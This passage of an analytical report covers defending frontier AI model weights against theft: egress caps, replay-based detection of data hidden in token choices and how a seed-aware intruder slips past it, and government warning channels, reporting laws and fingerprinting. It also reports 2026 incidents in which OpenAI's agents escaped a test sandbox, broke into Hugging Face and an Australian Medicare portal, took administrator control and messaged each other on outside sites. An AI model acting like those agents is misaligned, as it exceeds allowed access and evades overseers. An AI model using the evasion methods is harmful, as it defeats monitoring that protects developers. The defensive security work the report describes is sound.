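The simplest defense is egress limiting, a cap on how much data can leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, a thief can't have taken more than 10 GB, whatever method he used. Unlike Lockheed's method, egress limiting doesn't require the defender to recognize the intruder, his programs or his servers.

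Anthropic adopted such limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's report on ASL-3, the safeguards also include control over which software runs on staff computers and a requirement that two people approve certain actions. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes the traffic limits as meant to prevent anyone from taking the entire weights.

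In a passage reproduced by the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic said it expected to reach limits so low that "exfiltrating model weights before being detected is very difficult", even for an attacker who had got deep into its systems. The report describes the safeguards as protection against attackers who don't work for a state, and the policy quoted in the LessWrong post covered state hackers only when they used broad, untargeted methods. Most of the intruders in the six cases would fall outside that policy.

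A cap on outgoing data is easiest to apply where weights are stored or trained, because little data needs to leave. It is much harder to apply to the servers that answer customers, which must hold the weights to run the model. Rinberg and colleagues note that providers often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day. To make a 1 TB theft last 393 days, a developer would have to limit all data leaving the data center to 2.5 GB a day, which is too little to run a popular service.

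But text compresses well and weights generally don't, so a developer can compress its answers before they leave and set the cap lower. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable model should never write to customers. A weaker model, outside the protected area, would write the full answer and put questions to the stronger one, which could reply with only a few bits each time. The strong model's weights would then sit behind a very narrow channel. Customers would have to accept whatever quality the weaker model could reach with so little help.

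### Checking the answers for hidden data

If the cap has to leave room for customers' answers, an intruder who controls the server can hide the weights in those answers. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using random numbers. Often two tokens are about equally likely, so the intruder can use the choice between them to encode a 0 or a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account can then read the bits back. The text still looks normal, so filters that search for strings of numbers or odd wording won't catch it.

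The developer can catch it by fixing the seed, the starting value that determines the server's random numbers, and rerunning the same request with that seed on a separate, trusted machine. An uncompromised server should have picked the same tokens.

The two machines don't always agree, because chips add up long sums in slightly different orders, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The intruder can hide his changes among these ordinary mismatches. Rinberg and colleagues estimated how unlikely each token was, given the seed, and flagged those that ordinary error would rarely produce. On one mid-sized model, they calculated that this left the intruder less than 0.5 percent of the traffic to hide data in. For a 1 TB model and about a terabyte of traffic a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one.

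Copying the full weights would take longer than the typical spy in Mandiant's data goes unnoticed, but less time than the average BRICKSTORM intrusion did. If the thief compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, copying them would take about 50 days.

The false alarms matter as much as the slowdown. Rinberg and colleagues give their false-positive rate as 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. Even if the lower figure is right and applies to each token, 250 answers of about 280 tokens each would produce about seven false alarms, and a busy service sends 250 answers in very little time.

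Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the earlier paper's rule for judging tokens on four models. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the earlier paper. Because that paper had not specified how to combine results over time, they raised an alarm at the first token the rule classed as dangerous. This produced alarms on 98 to 100 percent of honest runs of 250 answers and caught none of the runs by an intruder who didn't know the seed.

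The replacement gathers weak evidence over many answers by keeping a running score that starts at one. The score can rise after an answer with a mismatch where the candidates were not close, and it can fall after an answer without one. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The rules keep an honest server's score from growing on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 1 in 200 for the chance that the honest error rate was misjudged brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1 percent. That limit holds only while the model, the machines and the mix of customers' requests stay as they were when the developer measured the error rate.

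The new test raised no false alarms. It caught every run by the intruder who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who does know the seed can work out which token the honest server would pick and choose a different one only when the two are nearly tied. The table gives the results for the fastest leak of this kind tested on each model.

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Runs caught within 250 answers |
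|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models made more honest mismatches in places where the candidates were far apart, which made it easier for an intruder to hide. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's parts. The paper suggests that this design may amplify small numerical errors, but notes that four models are too few to show it.

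The missed leaks are very slow. At 0.03 bits per token, one hidden bit takes about 33 tokens, so leaking a terabyte of weights takes about 263 trillion tokens. If a token is about four characters long and the service sends a terabyte of text a day, the leak would take nearly three years, or about nine months if the weights were compressed to a quarter of their size. It would also be spread across about a trillion answers. A test that found no leak in 250 answers might well find one if run on a million, unless the leak stays within the error rate the developer accepts as normal.

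Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't prevent the theft of small secrets. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key takes only about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers of the length in this experiment. If the key unlocks a stored copy of the weights, the intruder then only has to get that copy another way.

These tests all used models far smaller than the trillion-parameter example. They also cover only one way the weights could be stolen. Replaying answers won't reveal someone who copies a backup, or who reaches the weights through a researcher's account without touching the servers that answer customers.

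### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could manage each, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, one co-author's company. The scale has five security levels (SL), which describe the attackers a developer could probably stop. The table follows Rinberg and colleagues' definitions.

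| Level | Attacks the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level hackers |
| SL5 | Most of those hackers' top-priority operations |

Anthropic's ASL-3 belongs to a separate scale despite the similar name, though its stated aim of stopping attackers who don't work for states is closest to SL3. Rinberg and colleagues present their checks mainly as a step from SL3 to SL4. A state that badly wanted a leading model would presumably make stealing it a top priority, so SL5 is the relevant level.

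*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first version came out in 2026, turns the definition of that level into requirements for data centers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, RAND's lead author, calls for a national effort to reach it. Neither document is evidence that any developer has done so.

A developer can also lose much of its valuable knowledge without losing its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scale to the techniques and know-how behind a model and lists 44 ways to steal them. This knowledge is spread across code, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation can reveal some of it. It is much more like a contractor's documents than like weights, and a cap on outgoing data would do little to protect it.

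Rivals can also train their own models on the answers a developer's model gives, which is called distillation. Developers have sometimes noticed this. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. American agencies warned about distillation in September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation doesn't involve copying weights, and it goes through customer accounts that the developer can examine.

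### What developers have noticed so far

No AI developer is publicly known to have confirmed that an intruder copied the weights of one of its leading models, and few other breaches of AI developers are on public record. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI forum early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The stolen details are the kind of know-how that RAND's 2026 report covers. OpenAI told its staff in spring 2023, but not the public or the FBI, so the public learned of the theft more than a year after it happened.

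In the incidents of 2026 the developers' own AI agents broke into other people's systems. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools. The two best-documented incidents have these dates:

| Incident | Agents got in | Victim knew | Developer knew | Who found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI then found that its agents were involved |
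| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 September | 11 August | OpenAI, in a later review |

No weights were stolen in either incident, as far as the companies and the Australian government have disclosed. The largest file named in OpenAI's account contains 731 megabytes of test material, less than a thousandth the size of the example model.

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI was testing how well agents running its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, apparently to look for answers to the test, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the firm's own monitoring, which uses an AI model to sort through security alerts, caught the intrusion. Hugging Face published the notice on 16 July without knowing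 whose agents they were.

The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to unusual activity by agents inside its research systems. A day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies matched their evidence. These dates fit the account in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which cites unnamed people who said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted.

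OpenAI had seen signs earlier. In late May one of its teams observed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty traced it to the hacking test but decided not to stop the run. On 5 July, after a shared service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not know about the message board or grasp its importance at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

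Something similar happened at QinetiQ, where managers treated each warning as a separate incident. OpenAI had far better monitoring and far more money than QinetiQ, and its alerts did go off. It failed at the next step, where a person has to decide that an odd reading is worth stopping an experiment for. No cap or replay test can make that decision.

The agents are imperfect stand-ins for a state intruder. They made thousands of moves in a few days (Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events), far more than a patient spy would. But on 19 July they also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research computing, with access to credentials for the service that stores its secrets. OpenAI doesn't report that they reached any weights. It has since added several layers of monitoring, including detection of unusually large transfers, and set a goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes.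 It also claims that its new system for reading the models' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. That system wouldn't help against a human intruder, who leaves no such reasoning.

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got past restrictions on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. It told the agency 30 days later, on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a compilation of other outlets' reporting, adds that the notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate four days later. OpenAI says it found no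 evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government had not noticed the intrusion, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. Under Mandiant's scheme, this would probably count as a victim told by its attacker. OpenAI found the intrusion only because it was rereading old records after the Hugging Face breach. It had records of the agent's actions the whole time, but no developer would have such records of a foreign spy's actions.

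In other cases outsiders found the activity, or at least made it public. OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks (Nolan, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, caught agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models taking unauthorized actions during its own tests, as Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* describes how six sets of investigators found more than ten other websites, none disclosed by OpenAI, that its agents had used to exchange messages.

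## Who outside could tell an AI developer that its weights were stolen

Outsiders raised the alarm at QinetiQ, in Adelaide and at some of the Korean firms, and in 2026 outside investigators uncovered much of what OpenAI's agents had done on other people's websites. An AI developer whose own monitors missed a theft of weights would also depend on outsiders, who might be a government agency, a cloud company or a stranger who recognized the stolen model in use. No such warning is on public record, so we have to judge these sources by how they worked for other victims and by what governments have set up since.

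The warning would also have to come quickly. In Adelaide the partner organization knew about the intruder for at least 93 days before it told anyone. A thief can copy a terabyte over an ordinary office connection in 22 hours. If a cap on outgoing data stretched the copying to 122 days, a warning on day 93 would come while the thief still lacked about a quarter of the weights and could not run the model.

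### The American agencies

The FBI would probably tell the developer, since notifying hacking victims is already its job. The National Security Agency (NSA) is more likely to see the theft first, because it spies on foreign hackers. It has also had an AI Security Center since 2023, which advises on protecting AI systems. But the government would have to downgrade the NSA's classified findings before an FBI agent could share them with an employee who has no security clearance.

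The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the developers' models, so it knows their staff. It doesn't investigate break-ins or collect intelligence, but it has also tested Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, and its staff might notice one that behaved suspiciously like an American model.

The Biden administration made the clearest promise to warn AI developers. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, it made rivals' operations against the American AI industry a top-tier intelligence priority and told agencies to give developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information, according to a White House fact sheet. Intelligence priorities are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the Trump administration kept this one. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called for a center, led by the Department of Homeland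 Security, for sharing information about threats to AI security.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes the order's aim of protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". The main sharing arrangement to come out of the order, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, deals with software flaws rather than theft. The Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War run it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It collects the flaws that AI models find, checks them, removes duplicates and sends them to whoever can fix them. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that AI developers and providers of essential services will share what they find, but the White House's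 cyber director did not say which developers had joined.

A developer might learn from Gold Eagle that its remote-access equipment had a flaw, and fix the flaw before a spy used it. It wouldn't learn from Gold Eagle that a spy had already used the flaw, because the clearinghouse handles flaws and doesn't identify victims.

The order also led to a voluntary framework for government review of the most advanced models. Its text was still secret in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Outsiders therefore could not check whether it covers threats to the developers as well as dangers from their models. If it does, it could be the channel intended in the 2024 memorandum.

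CISA has the most practice at helping hacked companies on site, as it did for the American defense organization in 2021. But *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that CISA is missing from the task force. Experts told Geller that the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without it. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an earlier report that wanted the government to treat AI like other critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation would give developers access to a range of federal services and tools.

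### Who may hear a classified warning

An agency can give classified information only to someone with a security clearance and a reason to know it. Some employees of AI developers have clearances because their companies sell to the military and the intelligence agencies, but they may not be the people who run the servers. Clearances normally require American citizenship, which many AI researchers don't have, and a cleared executive who receives a secret warning can't simply forward it to staff without clearances.

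In 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances so that it could brief them on attacks on their websites, a senior FBI official told Reuters. It could do the same for executives at AI developers in a day or two. They would still need details they could pass on to their staff, such as a server's address or the name of a compromised account, which need not reveal how the government got them.

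### A short list of possible victims

Warning AI developers should be easier than warning defense contractors, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, while there are more than 10,000 cleared contractors. In 2012 and 2013, the agencies failed to pass on warnings partly because they didn't know which firms worked for the military's transport command. From January 2027, New York will require large AI developers to register, name contacts for government inquiries and keep those details current, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state will publish the list of companies without the contact details.

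An up-to-date contact would have prevented two of the failures already described. Staff in Adelaide mistook the government's responders for scammers, and OpenAI reported its agent's break-in at an Australian portal to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. But New York's list is for the state's regulator, so the FBI would need to ask for it or keep its own.

Weights are also stored in more places than there are developers. Developers rent servers from cloud companies, so an agency watching a hacker's server may see only the cloud company's address. It would warn the cloud company, which would then have to work out which customer was using the machine.

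The bigger limit is what the agencies can see. Some hackers, like the group behind BRICKSTORM, use a new server for each victim. A spy who sends the weights out through a popular file-storage service may never touch a server that the agencies watch. The agencies' best evidence might come later, from inside the foreign laboratory that received the weights.

An intelligence agency with a source in the laboratory holding the stolen weights would have a strong reason to keep quiet. If the developer suddenly changed every password and rebuilt its storage, the thieves would wonder who had talked. A warning would also help the developer less once the weights had been copied, though it might still protect the next model, which could be worth more than the stolen one. The agency would have to weigh the risk to its source against the benefit to a private company.

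Some developers may not want to give the government the access it would need to help. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on how the military could use its models, and Anthropic sued. A company in that position would presumably still take a call from the FBI, but it might refuse to let agents monitor its network. Developers with many foreign customers have another reason to hesitate, because the same network carries those customers' conversations. Japan had similar doubts when the NSA came to warn it.

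This objection affects what happens after a warning more than the warning itself, because an agency can send a network address and a date even to a company that dislikes the agency.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which warns companies, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence service that spies on hackers. A warning therefore passes through fewer offices than in the United States. The NCSC also runs a free service called Early Warning, which alerts a company when its registered network addresses or website names turn up in the NCSC's threat data. An AI developer could sign up as easily as any other company, though the alerts depend on the data containing its addresses. For classified matters, the NCSC has a scheme called Industry 100, which vets employees from all kinds of companies and brings them in part-time. A developer would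 need an employee in the scheme to receive warnings this way.

The European Union has no signals intelligence service of its own. A French developer such as Mistral would expect any warning to come from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, and a developer elsewhere would expect it from its own national agency. If one country's intelligence service learned of a theft in another, it would have to decide whether to share that information, and the same concern for sources would apply. Each country also grants its own security clearances.

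An allied intelligence service can warn a victim whose own government has seen nothing, as the NSA warned Japan. But Japan did little about the warning for about a year, and its government had far more authority over its own networks than any agency has over a developer's.

### Cloud companies and other victims

A prime contractor probably gave the tip in Adelaide, and the closest equivalent for an AI developer is its cloud company. Cloud companies measure outgoing data because they charge for it, and their figures don't depend on machines that an intruder inside the developer may control. A developer could ask for a warning whenever the total jumped. Sending one wouldn't require intelligence or security clearances, and a contract could set the terms in advance, so that nobody spent three months on legal questions as the partner in Adelaide did.

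An AI developer can't rely on its cloud company for a warning if the intruder is inside the cloud company itself, and a customer may be the one to notice. In June 2023 the State Department's security staff spotted odd access to its email, which Microsoft hosted, and told Microsoft. Microsoft then found that Chinese hackers had forged login tokens for many customers' mailboxes and had been reading them for about a month. The State Department had paid for more detailed logs than many customers got.

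Investigators of a separate breach might also come across a developer's files, as the Navy's investigators did with QinetiQ's. Mandiant does much of this investigative work, and its owner, Google, is both a leading AI developer and a cloud company that rents computing to rivals. A rival could therefore first learn of a theft from Google's security staff. They would have to reconcile warning the rival with their duty of confidence to the client whose breach they were investigating.

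Criminals who stole weights might also reveal the theft themselves, by demanding a ransom or offering the weights for sale. State intruders don't reveal their thefts, for the same reason they don't announce themselves to defense firms.

### What the law makes a developer report

Reporting laws can't help a developer discover its own intruder, but they could help the next victim if the office that receives a report passes it on. Most American rules written so far would seldom lead to a report of stolen weights.

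California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". One of the four kinds listed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury". A developer therefore doesn't have to report a spy who only copies the weights, because the copying itself injures nobody.

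Another kind of incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. Property includes intangible property, and a leading model might be worth more than $1 billion. But the definition also requires the model to do something, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A human thief copying the weights therefore wouldn't meet the definition, though a model that copied its own weights out of the company might.

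The 24-hour deadline for emergencies doesn't close the gap either. It applies only to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the theft must already count as a critical safety incident.

New York's first version was broader. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it required a report within 72 hours of events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, and unauthorized access to weights was one example. DWT explains that Hochul thought the bill too vague and had the legislature align it with California's. In March 2026 she signed the replacement, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It has California's condition about death or injury, word for word, so thefts of weights will usually go unreported once it takes effect in January 2027.

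New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so. This makes it harder to wait for an internal review to finish before reporting, as some Pentagon contractors did. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves room for such delays.

| Rule | When must a developer report stolen weights? | Deadline |
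|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery |
| New York, first version (replaced) | If the event suggests the model could cause critical harm | 72 hours |
| New York, from January 2027 | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| EU code of practice | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include copying weights | 5 days from awareness |
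| White House accord, September 2026 | No duty in the quoted text | None |

The European rule comes from the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and lists exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must report such a breach to the European Commission's AI Office even if no one has been hurt. Meta declined to sign when the code came out.

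Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord at the end of September, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes long passages that commit each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. One of the controls is to make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord followed a summer in which the companies' own agents broke into other people's systems, and the quoted passages address that danger. They don't mention the theft of weights or any report to the government. An auditor who checked whether a company's "detection" worked could also check whether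 it detected spies, if the company asked.

Both state laws also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure "unreleased" weights against transfer by insiders or outsiders. A developer that promised in its framework to report every theft would be legally required to do so, but it has little reason to make that promise. In New York, DWT notes, fines start at $1 million for a first violation and reach $3 million for later ones, which is small for companies of this size.

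If California or New York received a report, the state could share it with other government bodies. Neither state's law lists rival developers among the recipients, and both laws exempt the reports from public records requests. California's yearly summaries of incidents start in 2027 and New York's in 2028, both without names. A second developer breached by the same intruder could wait a year for a summary, which wouldn't identify the hackers.

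Both states must also let the public report incidents. Someone who recognized a stolen model could file a report, but the same condition about injury applies, and the reporting rules don't require the state to notify the developer.

New York has opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law that starts at the same time and adds outside audits. Both laws may not last, because Trump has told federal agencies to challenge state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

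### Recognizing a stolen model by its answers

Users can identify a model by its answers. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu online, and others noticed that it answered very much like a private model from Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of one of the company's older models, leaked by an employee of an early customer. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark for tracing it.

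A developer can prepare for such a case by planting a fingerprint. During training, it teaches the model to answer a set of secret prompts with odd responses that other models would be unlikely to give. If a suspicious service appears, the developer sends it the prompts.

Suppose the fingerprint is a set of planted answers to 20 prompts, and an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving each one. The chance that it gives three or more is about one in 900,000. Even if the thief erased most of the fingerprint by training the model further, three surviving answers would still be strong evidence.

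A developer that planted no identifying mark in its model can still compare the model's ordinary answers with those of a suspected copy. It asks both models the same questions with the randomness turned off, so that each always writes its most likely next token. An exact copy should write nearly the same text, though small numerical differences between machines can cause some variation. An imitation will usually choose a different token before long. The table shows how quickly the difference adds up, based on invented rates of agreement.

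| Suspect model | Agrees on each token | Writes the same 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 99.9% | 95% |
| Compressed copy | 99% | 61% |
| Imitation trained on the original's answers | 90% | 0.5% |

A few dozen questions would separate the last row from the other two. The test gets harder if the thief has trained the copy further, or if the service adds its own instructions to every question or doesn't let customers turn off the randomness in its answers. If the suspect model's owner publishes its weights, the developer can compare them directly with its own.

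Secret prompts can identify a stolen model only if outsiders can query it. A state might run the model on its own machines, for hacking or weapons research, and never give anyone else access. The developer could then send its prompts to every service in the world without finding the model, and would learn of the theft only through an intelligence source or a careless user.

The thief could also use the stolen model to train a new one and release only that. The secret prompts would probably not work on the new model, because it would be trained on ordinary questions and never see those prompts. It would still resemble the original, but so would a model trained on answers bought from the developer's public service.

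### Distillation, which developers have caught

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, has legitimate uses, and companies often distill their own models to make smaller ones. A rival that distills a developer's model has to pay for the answers, often through false accounts, and then train its own model on its own chips. Unlike a stolen copy, the result will usually be weaker than the original in some respects.

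On 8 September 2026 CISA, the NSA and the FBI jointly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models since at least late 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, the agencies estimated that the campaign involved billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. A billion tokens is about 4 GB of text, so the whole campaign may have moved less data than one copy of a large model's weights.

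The companies hid the volume of their requests by spreading them across multiple accounts, several cloud providers, resellers that pass requests on to many models, and subscriptions shared between developers, according to TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba*. Each American company saw only part of the traffic, so the agencies asked the American companies to share what they knew, watch for unusual prompts and accounts, and subtly alter their answers when they suspected distillation, to make the answers less useful for training.

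The advisory came almost two years after the activity it describes began, and developers had already acted on some of it. OpenAI and Microsoft had banned accounts they suspected, according to *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026), and Anthropic had published its own count of fraudulent accounts. The advisory therefore partly repeated what developers had found. But the agencies also named the companies involved and the models affected, and addressed the whole industry at once, which nobody did for the military's transport contractors.

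Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, also makes weight theft harder to identify. Chinese companies aren't the only ones that do it, and Elon Musk has admitted that xAI has too. If a foreign model answers like Claude or GPT, distillation is the likelier explanation. A developer that found no matching traffic in its own records couldn't rule it out, because the requests may have come through resellers. News reports often call distillation "stealing" a model, so a report that uses the word may not be claiming that the weights were taken.
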